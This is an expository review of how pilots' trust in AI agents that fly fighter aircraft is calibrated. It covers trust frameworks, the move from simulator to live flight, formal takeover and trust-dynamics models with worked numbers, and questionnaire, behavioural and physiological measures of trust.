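# Calibrated trust in AI that flies aircraft, from the simulator to operational use

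## Trust, reliance and the automated cockpit

Calibrated trust is trust that matches how well a machine actually performs. Researchers developed the idea while studying factory controllers, autopilots and ship navigation systems. It now matters in military aviation because AI programs fly fighter aircraft in tests with a pilot aboard. The pilot should leave the program in control when it flies better than a human would, and switch it off when it does not. Engineers train these programs in simulators, and pilots may first encounter them there too. It is therefore important that the trust a pilot forms in a simulator still matches the program's performance in a real aircraft.

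### A pilot with two jobs

In a dogfight, which is close-range air combat within sight of the opponent, an AI program called the agent can fly the fighter while the pilot on board attends to the wider battle. DARPA, the US military's research agency, describes this division of work in *ACE*, a description of its Air Combat Evolution programme. The human may choose the overall strategy, the targets and the weapons, and the agent handles the details of manoeuvre. In *Toward Calibrating Trust in Autonomy*, a presentation by the company SoarTech, Taylor (2022) adds that the pilot can take over at any moment but is busy with other tasks, which makes the arrangement difficult.

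*Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation* (Highland, Schnell and colleagues, 2022) reports a live-flight study in which nine pilots did a mission manager's task while monitoring an agent that controlled their own aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers tracked where the pilots looked, how hard they were working and when they disengaged the agent. Knowing when to take over is harder than doing it, which can be simple. DARPA (2026) describes F-16s, modified for AI testing, in which the pilot changes between human and AI control with one switch.

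Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, would call this pilot "on the loop", meaning that the pilot receives updates and gives guidance while the machine acts on its own. A human "in the loop" approves each action before the machine carries it out, which suits slow decisions such as planning a route. Dogfights move too fast for the pilot to approve every turn, so the pilot has to trust the agent to take most actions without review.

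### Trust is an attitude and reliance is an action

Hobbs and Li take their definition of trust from Lee and See (2004), as does Taylor. In *Trust in Automation*, a review of research on trust between people and in machines, Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that a system will help achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they could be harmed. If pilots knew for certain what the agent would do, or had nothing to lose when it failed, they would hardly need to trust it.

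Trustworthiness is how well the system actually performs in a given situation, whatever anyone believes about it. In Taylor's slides, the word also covers perceived performance, but the two need separate names because the problem is the difference between them. Reliance is what the person does, such as leaving the agent in control, following its advice or not checking on it.

Lee and See connect trust to reliance through a chain borrowed from social psychology. Beliefs about a system shape trust, which is an attitude towards it. Trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and that intention leads to reliance if circumstances allow. Workload, perceived risk, the pilot's confidence in their own flying, the effort of engaging the system and the time available also affect the later links in the chain.

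A pilot can distrust an agent and still rely on it. Suppose a pilot has come to distrust an agent after watching it turn late in several fights. In the next fight, a missile battery becomes active beneath three uncrewed aircraft that the pilot is directing and that no one else can move. The pilot still distrusts the agent but leaves it flying, because moving the three aircraft leaves no attention to spare. A pilot who trusts the automation may also fly by hand because there is no time to engage it.

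Some authors whom Lee and See review define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable, or as the vulnerable state itself, rather than as an attitude. Lee and See object that such definitions mix the effect of trust with the effects of everything else that shapes behaviour. In a cockpit, for example, a researcher who counted minutes without a takeover as minutes of trust would record an overloaded pilot as a confident one. Reliance is also a matter of degree, as Lee and See acknowledge, though they treat it as a choice between on and off for simplicity. One pilot may check an engaged agent every few seconds while another hardly looks at it.

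### How overtrust and undertrust do damage

Overtrust is trust that exceeds the system's trustworthiness, and it can lead to misuse, which is relying on the system where it cannot do the job. Undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of the system's trustworthiness, and it can lead to disuse, which is rejecting a system that would have helped. Lee and See give two examples of misuse. The pilots of an Airbus A320 did not take manual control as the autopilot flew it into a crash, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not notice that the navigation system had failed, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

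Overtrust does much of its harm by making people check a system less often. They then miss some of its faults, and the faults they miss cannot lower their trust. In experiments that Lee and See review, people whose only task was to monitor automation caught almost all its failures, but people who monitored highly reliable automation alongside other tasks did much worse. The result held when experimenters repeated the work with experienced pilots and with rare faults. This is a concern for AI that flies aircraft, because its purpose is to free the pilot for other tasks. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, accordingly treat the division of attention between the agent and the rest of the fight as a central problem of such cockpits.

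A pilot who misses a failure may still have been monitoring sensibly. Checking takes time and attention, so if failures are rare enough, a sensible pilot will check only now and then and will sometimes miss one. Lee and See allow that this kind of monitoring may be close to optimal. A missed failure is therefore weak evidence of overtrust until someone has worked out how often the pilot should have been checking.

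Undertrust tends to persist for a different reason. A pilot can keep watching a system that only points out targets, even without acting on its output, but can see how an agent flies only while it is in control. After taking over, the pilot can't see what the agent would have done next, and so gets no evidence that might restore trust. Lee and See offer this as one reason why trust in such systems may not fully recover after their reliability improves. The same pilot may trust too much at first and too little later. According to Hobbs and Li, people tend to start by assuming that automation is perfect, and their trust then drops quickly at the first mistake.

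Whether a pilot is wrong to rely on automation in a given case also depends on how well the pilot would have flown by hand, and formal models make this comparison exact. Trust is also different from safety. Hobbs and Li point out that people may use a system safely without trusting it, or trust an unsafe use of it.

### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See describe appropriate trust by three properties. Calibration is the correspondence between a person's trust and what the system can do. They draw it as a graph with capability along the bottom and trust up the side. Calibrated trust lies on the rising diagonal, with overtrust above the line and undertrust below it. Suppose an agent wins eight in ten dogfights that begin with neither side at an advantage. A pilot who expects about eight wins is well calibrated. One who expects ten will be slow to intervene, and one who expects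 four will probably take over in fights the agent was about to win. (Putting trust as an expected number of wins is a simplification, since trust is also partly a feeling.)

Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. Suppose another agent wins 95% of fights when it starts behind its opponent and 55% when the opponent starts behind it, and that the two kinds of fight are equally common. A pilot who estimates these rates at 77% and 73% is exactly right on average, at 75%, but wrong by 18 percentage points in each kind of fight. The pilot trusts the agent too little when it has the advantage and too much when it is at a disadvantage. In any study that compares average trust with average performance, this pilot would appear well calibrated.

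Specificity is whether trust attaches to the right part of the system and the right moment. Functional specificity concerns the part. If an agent turned and climbed very well but tracked opponents poorly through its infrared sensor, a pilot with high functional specificity would trust its manoeuvring and monitor its tracking. People can make such distinctions between separate controllers. In the simulated industrial plants that Lee and See discuss, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But Hobbs and Li note that a neural network is in effect a black box to its user, which probably gives a pilot fewer separate parts to judge.

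The second kind is temporal. The agent may fly well, lose its opponent against the sun for ten seconds, and then fly well again. Ideally the pilot's trust would fall and rise with its performance. If trust lags, the pilot may take over just after the trouble has passed and hand control back just before the next lapse. Lee and See compare this to a time delay that makes reliance unstable. But a person can follow such changes only so closely. Taylor found that agents revise their assessment of a fight several times within a second, and concluded that displays must slow this information down to a rate pilots can perceive.

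Some changes in capability are easier to anticipate than others. *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019), a study of automated driving, distinguishes a system's limitations, which are conditions outside its design, from malfunctions, which occur without warning in conditions it was designed for. A pilot can learn in advance that an agent has no training against two opponents at once, but has to catch a sudden sensor fault as it happens.

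Evidence from working life also suggests that a single question, such as "do you trust the system?", misses how trust varies. *Trustworthy AI* (2025) reports observations of and interviews with British air traffic controllers. Their trust shifted with the situation and with shared experience, and the study calls these shifts "trust contours". It describes how people in an established profession work and does not compare their trust with measured performance.

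### From simulation to operational use

An AI pilot typically begins in a computer simulation, where the agent flies a mathematical model of an aircraft against modelled opponents. *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents* (2026) explains that agents need large amounts of practice, and that data from real aircraft are scarce, expensive and often classified. The more closely the simulated aircraft, sensors and weapons match real ones, the more of what the agent learns carries over to real aircraft. No pilot supervises the agent at this stage, but the results may still shape trust, because reputation affects trust before any direct contact. A pilot who has heard that an agent beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator in 2020 will already have an opinion of AI pilots before flying with one.

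A piloted simulator adds the human supervisor, along with displays, competing tasks and a way to take over. This lets researchers measure trust and reliance, and repeat the same failure for every participant. They cannot easily reproduce the vulnerability in Lee and See's definition of trust, because a participant may lose the fight or some professional pride but is in no physical danger. Participants also do not feel the forces of flight. Taylor's team built a virtual-reality display with an indicator of the agent's coming turns, and expected it to be more useful in real flight, where a hard turn presses the pilot into the seat with several times the normal force of gravity. Lee and See do not dismiss laboratory work for these reasons, since field studies also find that trust matters, but they caution that some of the judgements behind trust develop from procedures, colleagues and long experience,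 which a short experiment may not reproduce.

Live flight adds motion, g-forces, physical danger and the differences between a real aircraft and its model. In December 2022 engineers loaded AI agents into the X-62A, a modified F-16. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences" from the simulated results. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) notes that the agents also had to stay within actual airspace boundaries while they manoeuvred.

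Yet a live flight can include a lot of simulation. In those 2022 flights, the opponents and weapons were simulated and a safety pilot was aboard to take control if anything went wrong, which removed part of the danger. In April 2026, an agent steered the X-62 towards an airborne target using live infrared data (Kohler, *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*). Ryan (2026), in *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*, counts 27 such intercepts against a T-38 jet over eight flights, and reports that earlier tests relied more on simulated information about the target. A sensor can lose its target or misplace it, so an agent that performed well on perfect information may be less trustworthy on real data, even if its software has not changed.

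The software that flies the X-62 changes over time. Fortune (2024) describes a cycle in which the programs learn in a simulator and then fly, after which engineers feed the flight data back. A pilot who came to trust an agent in March may therefore be flying with a different version in June.

In operational use, the agent also faces an enemy who studies it and adapts to it, and conditions that no test planner chose. DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements*, which describes a successor programme, lists fully integrated sensors, larger engagements, changing conditions and uncertainty, all of which earlier research had avoided. According to DARPA, James Valpiani, who managed that programme, said in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about how far combat AI would be trustworthy in war. The pilot may also supervise the agent from another aircraft. Singsit (2026), in *F-22 directs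 YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*, reports that an F-22 has directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A in flight. The YFQ-44A is a collaborative combat aircraft, built to fly with crewed fighters and carry out their pilots' orders. The supervising pilot cannot feel it turn and will not be aboard if it crashes.

DARPA's *Training AI to Win a Dogfight* (2019) describes the programme's early plan, which was to raise difficulty and realism only once pilots were confident that the agents were trustworthy. This plan uses confidence gained at one step to justify moving to the next, so the central question here is whether trust formed at one step is still appropriate at the next.

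Calibration can fail in more than one way. The agent may get worse while the pilot's trust stays the same, for example when a real sensor replaces perfect information. The agent may perform just as before while fear or g-forces lower the pilot's trust in it. Or trust and trustworthiness may both hold steady while reliance changes, because a mistake could now kill someone. Telling these cases apart requires measuring the pilot's trust, the pilot's behaviour and the agent's performance in the same situations, at both steps. Highland and colleagues recorded possible signs of trust in real time, but left sorting these measurements into appropriate trust, overtrust and undertrust to future work.

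## Models of when to rely on the automation

Formal models quantify how well an agent would fly, how well the pilot would fly instead, and what the pilot believes. Researchers can then work out which decisions go wrong when the agent moves from a simulator to a real aircraft.

### Three probabilities of success

Okamura and Yamada (2020), in *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, use three probabilities. P_auto is the probability that the agent will succeed at a task. P_man is the probability that the person would succeed by doing it manually. P_trust is the person's estimate of P_auto, which places trust on the same scale as trustworthiness. Taylor applies a slightly simplified version to pilots who supervise a dogfighting agent:

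- Overtrust: P_trust > P_man and P_man > P_auto. The pilot thinks the agent is the better flyer, but the pilot is better.
- Undertrust: P_trust < P_man and P_man < P_auto. The pilot thinks they are the better flyer, but the agent is better.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 95% of simulated fights (P_auto = 0.95). The pilot would succeed in 85% without it (P_man = 0.85) and estimates the agent's success rate at 93% (P_trust = 0.93). The pilot leaves the agent on because P_trust exceeds P_man, and this is the right choice because P_auto also exceeds P_man.

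In real aircraft, imperfect sensors reduce the agent's P_auto to 0.75, and g-forces make the pilot fly a little worse, which reduces P_man to 0.80. If P_trust stays at 0.93, the pilot overtrusts the agent and still leaves it on, although flying by hand would now succeed in five more of every hundred fights.

The pilot can also trust the agent too little. Suppose the agent performs well in real flight and P_auto is 0.90, but the motion unsettles the pilot and P_trust falls to 0.70. If P_man is 0.80, the pilot takes over because P_trust is lower than P_man, even though the agent would have done better. This undertrust leads to ten fewer successes in every hundred attempts.

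The conditions are narrower than the plain definition of overtrust as trust above trustworthiness, because they cover only errors that lead to a wrong decision. A pilot who estimates the agent's rate at 0.93 when it is really 0.85 trusts it too much, but if P_man is 0.80, leaving it on is still correct. The same belief would lead to a wrong decision if P_auto fell below 0.80.

Okamura and Yamada's original version also separates P_man from the pilot's own estimate of it, which is self-confidence. The pilot chooses using this estimate, but the true value determines whether the choice is right. For example, a pilot might correctly judge the simulated agent's rate to be 0.95 but believe their own is 0.97 when it is 0.85. This pilot takes over and does worse than the agent would. This counts as undertrust under the conditions, even though the pilot's trust in the agent is accurate. More evidence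 about the agent would not help, because the pilot's mistake is about their own flying.

Okamura and Yamada included the person's own accuracy (P_man) in their definitions because trust is hard to measure and choices are easy to observe. When someone hands a task to the automation, Okamura and Yamada infer that the person's trust in it (P_trust) exceeds their self-confidence. A monitoring system then needs to know only whether the automation's accuracy (P_auto) is higher or lower than P_man. This was easy to determine in their online drone experiment on warning cues, because they set the automation's accuracy at 90% in good weather and 50% in bad, and participants' own accuracy stayed between 80% and 90%.

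There are no such figures for a dogfight. Taylor proposed that separate software should estimate the agent's chance of success from its past performance in similar situations, but found this hard to compute. P_man may be even harder to estimate. It should be the pilot's chance of success after taking over, perhaps in a bad position and after looking elsewhere, rather than the pilot's record in fights flown by hand from the start. If that chance is only 0.60, an agent with a 0.75 chance is still the better choice.

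Trust is also hard to infer from the choices of an overloaded pilot, who may rely on an agent they distrust because they have no attention to spare. Okamura and Yamada suggest multiplying P_man by a coefficient, γ, that is below 1 when the person would rather not do the task manually. With γ at 0.85, a P_man of 0.80 counts as 0.68, so a pilot whose trust has fallen to 0.70 still leaves the agent flying. Okamura and Yamada did not measure γ, but they propose doing so in experiments where people do two tasks at once.

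Kaneko and Yamada (2024), in *Predicting Trust Dynamics with Dynamic SEM in Human-AI Cooperation*, tried to predict overtrust one step before it occurs. Their statistical model was right 90% of the time on the earlier drone data and 98% of the time in a simulated driving task with 49 participants. Simpler forecasting methods were right less than 60% and about 85% of the time, respectively. On the drone data, every warning of overtrust was correct, but the model missed 28% of the cases. They tested those predictions on the same data they had used to build the model, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is.

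### When some failures cost more than others

So far every failure has counted equally. To drop that assumption, let L_auto be the loss if the agent fails, L_man the loss if the pilot fails after taking over, and c the cost of the takeover itself, which is mostly attention withdrawn from the wider battle. Leaving the agent on has an expected loss of (1 − P_auto) × L_auto. Taking over has an expected loss of (1 − P_man) × L_man + c. Taking over is worth it when it has the smaller expected loss, which rearranges to:

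P_auto < 1 − [(1 − P_man) × L_man + c] / L_auto

The pilot should take over if the agent's chance of success is below the threshold on the right-hand side. Suppose P_man is 0.80, L_man is 40 and c is 2, with losses in any unit. If the loss from an agent failure is also 40, the threshold is 0.75. If that loss is 100, perhaps because the agent hits the ground more often when it fails, the threshold is 0.90. An agent that succeeds 85% of the time should therefore be left on in the first case but not in the second, although it succeeds more often than the pilot in both.

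Danger has a different effect if it makes the pilot's and the agent's failures equally worse. Raising both losses from 40 to 400 moves the threshold only from 0.75 to 0.795, and no further increase can move it past 0.80, the pilot's own success rate. Greater danger makes the penalty for taking over matter less, so a pilot who is slightly better than the agent should be readier to step in. But it does not justify taking over from an agent that succeeds more often than the pilot, unless the agent's failures are worse than the pilot's.

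Psychological threshold models describe when people choose to rely on automation. One is IMPACTS-H, from Defence Research and Development Canada. *Trust Management for Human-AI Symbiosis* (Hou, 2024) sets out its design, in which software compares the operator's trust with the trust that the system deserves. When the result falls outside set limits, the software takes corrective action, such as giving an explanation. Hou left the evaluation of a prototype to future work.

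Wang, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft*, use the model to explain takeovers: a person intervenes when their trust is below the level they require at that moment. They describe this required level as rising with perceived risk during takeoff and landing, based on trust curves that crew members reconstructed after the flights.

The confidence level a pilot requires before relying on the agent may differ from the calculated threshold. A pilot who feels the aircraft shake may require near certainty when the calculated threshold is 0.80. In a simulator, where a crash does no harm, a pilot may let the agent continue even when its confidence is below the threshold, to see what it does.

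### Three changes between simulator and aircraft

Moving from a simulator to a real aircraft can change P_auto, P_trust or the threshold below which the pilot takes over. The table gives an example of each. In every row except the last, all failures are equally bad and a takeover carries no penalty, so the threshold equals P_man, which is 0.85 in the simulator and 0.80 in flight.

| Case | P_auto | P_trust | Pilot's threshold | What the pilot does | Is it right? |
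|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.85 | Leaves the agent on | Yes |
| Flight: reliability falls | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.80 | Leaves the agent on | No |
| Flight: trust falls | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 | Takes over | No |
| Flight: threshold rises | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.96 | Takes over | Only if the agent's failures cost over four times as much as the pilot's |

The pilot takes over in both of the last two rows, so counting takeovers alone would not distinguish them, but they call for different remedies. A pilot whose trust has fallen may need to see more of the agent's successes. More successes would do little for a pilot whose threshold has risen, because that pilot already thinks well of the agent. A better sense of how serious the agent's failures would be might help, as might a separate safety system that makes them less serious.

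Changes can also cancel out. If the agent's reliability falls to 0.75 while fear raises the pilot's threshold to 0.95, a pilot whose trust is still 0.93 will take over. That is the right decision, but the pilot has not noticed that the agent got worse and will leave it on once the fear wears off.

### How successes and failures change trust

The examples above treat trust as a fixed number, but it changes as the pilot watches the agent. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, model this with two running scores, α for the evidence in the agent's favour and β for the evidence against it. Predicted trust is the share of the total that is favourable:

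trust = α / (α + β)

Each success adds a weight w_s to α, and each failure adds a weight w_f to β. Say a pilot starts with α = 8 and β = 2, and that failures weigh three times as much as successes (w_s = 1, w_f = 3):

- At the start, trust is 8/10 = 0.80.
- After one success, it is 9/11 = 0.82.
- After a second success, it is 10/12 = 0.83.
- After a failure, it is 10/15 = 0.67.

The pilot would then have to see 15 successes in a row before trust returned to 0.83.

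If the agent's reliability is a constant r, trust eventually settles at:

r × w_s / [r × w_s + (1 − r) × w_f]

With equal weights, long-run trust equals the agent's success rate, r, and is therefore calibrated. If failures weigh three times as much as successes, trust in an agent that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 0.75. A pilot with a P_man of 0.80 would then keep taking over from the agent, even though it flies better, however long they watched it. *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales* (2024) fitted much closer weights, 3.79 for success and 4.54 for failure, which would put long-run trust in the same agent at 0.88.

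The same equation shows how a long simulator record can slow a pilot's reaction to an agent that performs worse in real flight. A pilot who starts from the same scores but weighs successes and failures equally would have trust of 103/110, or about 0.94, after 95 successes and 5 failures in the simulator. If the agent then succeeds on 75% of real flights and the pilot would succeed on 80%, trust would take about 300 real flights to fall to 0.80, the point where the pilot starts taking over. A pilot who gives failures triple weight would reach that point after 16. So the bias that leaves a pilot with too little trust in a steady agent also protects them when the agent gets worse. These calculations go beyond the model's tested range, since Guo and Yang assume constant reliability and leave the case of a changing agent to further research.

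Guo and Yang tested the model on 39 people who had worked with four simulated drones that flagged possible threats, and who had reported their trust after each of 100 trials. To predict one person's trust, they learned typical weights from the other 38, then used that person's first ten reports and every tenth report afterwards. The typical error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.101 and 0.139 for two earlier models. Guo and Yang had simplified those models to use only the drones' performance, without information such as how often people intervened. For most participants, failures did affect trust more than successes. But an error of 0.07 is large compared with the margins that decide a takeover, such as the 0.05 in the overtrust example.

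The equation also doesn't fit everyone. Some participants' trust swung widely throughout, and four people reported almost no trust from start to finish. Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, found similar variation among 51 people supervising a simulated search by a team of robots. About 59% gained and lost trust at roughly similar speeds, 33% lost it faster than they gained it, and 8% gained it faster. Models fitted to one person sometimes predicted that person's second session worse than models fitted to a group of similar people. Williams and colleagues attribute this to people responding differently in the two sessions, even though these took place in the same simulator with only a short rest between them. A model fitted to a pilot in a simulator may therefore predict that pilot's trust poorly in flight.

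*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) fitted a different model to data from people clearing a table with a robot, and found that failures appeared to reduce trust more when trust was already high. In Guo and Yang's equation, failures also reduce high trust more, for a given amount of experience. A pilot who arrives from the simulator with very high trust may therefore react strongly to an early failure in flight, unless long experience has made that trust hard to change.

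People carry beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one setting to another. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people work with a simulated AI that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel plans and 90% on questions about images. Participants who ended one task with a belief in the AI's accuracy 10 points higher began the next task 3 to 4 points higher, although the tasks had little in common. Within a task, their beliefs moved in the right direction, but about half as fast as probability theory prescribes. The participants were online workers with a small bonus at stake. Still, a pilot who goes from the simulator to a real aircraft with the same agent doing the same job has more reason to carry beliefs over than they did.

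### What a clean record proves

A pilot or a test team may feel sure of an agent because it has never failed. How sure they should be depends on the number of trials. If the agent's true success rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is p multiplied by itself n times, or p^n. The 95% lower bound is the value of p at which such a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

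lower bound = 0.05^(1/n)

An agent with a success rate below the bound would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time.

A 5–0 win, as in the 2020 simulator contest, gives a lower bound of 0.55 on the true rate. Twenty fights without a failure give 0.86. It takes 59 to show a rate of at least 95%, 299 to show 99%, and 2,995 to show 99.9%. One failure raises the number needed for 95% from 59 to 93. The true rate may be much higher than the bound, but the record alone is not enough to show that.

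The bound requires the trials to be independent, which is a strong condition. The X-62 flew 27 live-target intercepts, and 27 independent trials without a failure would give a bound of 0.89. But the intercepts took place over eight flights, and those on the same flight share the same weather, crew and perhaps software. If each flight amounted to one trial, the bound would be 0.69. The problem can be worse in a simulator, where repeating nearly the same fight a thousand times adds little evidence beyond the first few runs.

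The bound also applies only to the mix of conditions in the trials. An agent might succeed 98% of the time with a clear sensor picture and 40% of the time with a poor one. If 5% of simulated fights have a poor picture, its overall success rate is 95%. If half of real fights do, its rate is 69%. Running more simulated fights in the original proportions would not reveal this drop. Estimating the rate in flight requires testing the agent in each condition and knowing how often each one occurs, which is difficult when an enemy is trying to create the worst conditions.

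*Trust in automated vehicles* (2023) makes a similar point about drivers, arguing that experience should be measured by the range of situations a person has met, not the distance driven. It describes a study in which 15 people read in the manual about the limitations of adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, and then used it on ten drives over two months. Their trust rose steeply after the first drive and levelled off after the fifth, and they forgot the limitations they never met on the road. A pilot could likewise learn in a briefing that an agent performs badly with poor sensor data, then forget the warning after seeing it win 59 simulated fights with clear data.

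### Whether pilots hold such probabilities

One objection to these models is that pilots in a turning fight don't think in numbers like 0.93. People can state such numbers when asked, and in the experiment with three tasks the stated beliefs predicted who would let the AI answer. But Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalyzed those data in *The Belief Update Gate* and found that 67.3% of the stated beliefs did not change after participants learned whether the AI had been right. The beliefs that did change followed the prescribed changes closely.

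An unchanged answer could mean that the person learned nothing, or that their belief shifted too little for them to bother moving the slider. A stated 80 may mean little more than "fairly good". The data don't show which explanation is right, but in either case, smooth updating after every trial, as in Guo and Yang's equation, describes an average better than it describes an individual.

People may not need a running estimate to decide when to rely on automation. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that bases its decisions on remembered instances. The model matched people's decisions to rely on an automated assistant in a drone search task. If pilots work this way, a pilot who thinks well of the agent overall could still take over in a fight that resembles an earlier failure. What pilots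 learn in the simulator would then carry over to the aircraft only to the extent that real fights resemble the simulated ones they remember.

The objection weakens P_trust, and with it any precise forecast of when a given pilot will take over. Wang and colleagues concede that accounts of trust built from its contributing factors, including theirs, can't yet make detailed numerical predictions. But the objection doesn't affect P_auto and P_man, which describe performance. Whatever the pilot thinks, leaving on an agent that succeeds 75% of the time loses more fights than flying by hand at 80%. The cost calculation and the clean-record bound stand for the same reason.

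It is reasonable to treat P_trust as shorthand for whatever makes the pilot choose as they do, but this makes the models too easy to fit. If a pilot takes over in one simulated fight in ten and three real fights in ten, lower trust, a higher threshold or greater self-confidence would each explain the difference equally well. Choosing between these explanations requires a measure of trust that does not come from the takeovers. The two kinds of measure can agree. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues, 2025) modelled trust from how people used a delivery robot while busy with a second task, and the estimates corresponded to the trust that people reported. The robot put no one in danger, however, so the study could not show whether the agreement holds when fear raises the threshold.

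## Simulator experiments and the measurement of trust

Researchers measure trust in simulator experiments mainly with questionnaires, which record what people say about the system, behavioural measures, which record how they use it, and physiological measures, which record how their bodies respond. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) reviews methods of all three kinds. The three kinds of measure often give different results, so whether an experiment finds high or low trust can depend on which one the researchers used.

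### What pilots say

In most trust questionnaires, people rate how much they agree with each statement in a list. Some questionnaires measure a general tendency to trust machines, and others measure trust in a system the person has just used. The table lists five scales from experiments with military pilots and drone operators. The quoted statements appear in Wilson, Long and colleagues (2021), *Designing a Trust Manipulation for Unmanned Aerial Systems*, and in Mator and Piper's slides, *The contagion effect of trust in multi-UAV systems*.

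| Scale | When people answer | Form | What they rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Propensity to Trust Questionnaire | Before the task | 6 statements | "Generally, I trust automated agents" |
| Perfect Automation Schema | Before the task | 6 statements | "If an automated system makes an error, then it is broken" |
| Checklist for Trust between People and Automation | After a trial or mission | 12 statements, rated 1 to 7 | Statements of trust and of distrust |
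| Trust Perception Scale for human-robot interaction | After a mission | 12 items, rated 0 to 100 | How dependable, predictable and responsive the system was |
| Continuous Online Numerical Score (CONS) | During the mission | One rating, 1 to 5 | Trust at that moment |

Post-mission questionnaires miss changes in trust during the mission. A pilot who lost trust for thirty seconds and then regained it may report only the final feeling. To avoid this, Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues designed CONS, a trust rating that stays on the screen throughout the mission and that the operator can change at any time (*Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments*, 2023). But a single rating cannot show whether a pilot distrusts an agent's flying or its sensors.

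None of these scales has the same units as performance, which makes it hard to measure calibration with them. A pilot who rates an agent 4 out of 5 is not estimating that it will win 80% of its fights. Researchers can check whether ratings rise and fall with the agent's reliability, but to say that a pilot trusts it too much, they also need the pilot's estimate of its success rate or a decision that turned out to be wrong.

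### What pilots do

Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, list five behaviours that researchers use as signs of trust:

- compliance, which is following the automation's recommendations
- delegation, which is giving it a task the person could do by hand
- intervention, which is overriding it or taking manual control
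- reliance, which is leaving it alone, even when it makes mistakes
- response time, which is how long the person takes to act on its alerts

Hartzler and colleagues add a measure of whether people check a recommendation before accepting it. Studies in real aircraft have used similar measures, such as the cross-check ratio and the time per disengagement.

Researchers can record behaviour continuously without interrupting the pilot. But people can rely on a system for reasons other than trust, as the overloaded pilot did. Ranes and colleagues measured how large this problem can be. Seventeen US Army aviators each completed four trials of about five minutes at a computer, managing four tasks at once: communications, system monitoring, target tracking and resource management. They could hand any task to automation at any time, and a prompt suggested doing so when their performance dropped.

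Aviators who were more inclined to trust machines in general also reported more trust after the trials. Neither measure predicted how much they used the automation, but the type of task did. They handed over resource management in 59 of 68 trials and tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to accept a prompt when their workload was high. A sample of 17 is too small to rule out a weak link between stated trust and use, but these results give little support for using a questionnaire to predict how much a busy pilot will use automation.

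*Dissociation of subjective and objective measures of trust in vehicle automation* (Petkac, Sato and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar disagreement among 25 people in a driving simulator. The simulated car drove itself the same way for everyone, but the researchers told one group to keep their hands on the wheel and watch the road, and the other only to be ready to take over if the car asked. Each person then went through eight near-collisions. The researchers used video to score hand position at five moments around the collision warning, on a scale from 1 (both hands at rest) to 5 (at least one hand at the top of the wheel). Earlier research had linked higher hand positions to lower reported trust.

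The group told to supervise the car averaged 3.60 for hand position and the other group 2.45, which would suggest that the supervisors trusted the car less, but two questionnaires showed no significant difference between the groups. The supervisors had been told to keep their hands on the wheel, which could explain their higher scores without any difference in trust. The only significant correlation between hand position and the questionnaires was also in the wrong direction, because people in the non-supervising group who reported more distrust kept their hands lower. The study shows that the two kinds of measure can disagree, but it gives no reason to prefer hand position.

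Part of the disagreement may come from timing. Hartzler and colleagues point out that researchers usually record behaviour during a task and ask about trust afterwards, when it may have changed. Questionnaires also mostly record beliefs about the system, whereas behaviour depends on perceived risk as well. The two measures agreed better when Hartzler and colleagues collected CONS ratings during a simulated search for tornado survivors, in which 28 participants directed four or eight drones and software suggested flight paths that were sometimes poor. Participants behaved in ways that suggested high trust more often when they reported high trust.

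### What their bodies show

Physiological measures include heart rate, the variation in time between heartbeats, skin conductance (which rises with sweating), pupil size and electrical activity in the brain. Sensors can record them continuously, and the pilot doesn't have to answer any questions. Changes in these measures are hard to interpret, though. A pilot's heart may race because the agent has made a worrying turn, an enemy has fired a missile, or the pilot is working hard. Ranes and colleagues left such measures out of their analysis of trust because they reflect arousal, which is closer to stress than to trust.

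*Potential Indicators of Team Trust Measured in a Next Generation Combat Vehicle Simulator* (Crowell, Forster and colleagues, 2023) looks for signs of trust in data from soldiers who had carried out missions in a simulated armoured vehicle. It compares about 300 physiological and behavioural variables with the soldiers' answers to three trust questionnaires. Heart rate, heart-rate variability, breathing rate, some brain signals, variation in pupil size and gaze position correlated with trust in the autonomous systems.

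Even if none of the 300 variables were related to trust, about 15 would pass the usual 5% significance test against any one questionnaire by chance. Heart rate, heart rate variability and breathing rate also correlated with the soldiers' trust in each other, so a change in them would not show whether a person had lost trust in the machine or in a colleague. Crowell and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory. They plan experiments that deliberately raise and lower trust, which would better test whether these signals change with it.

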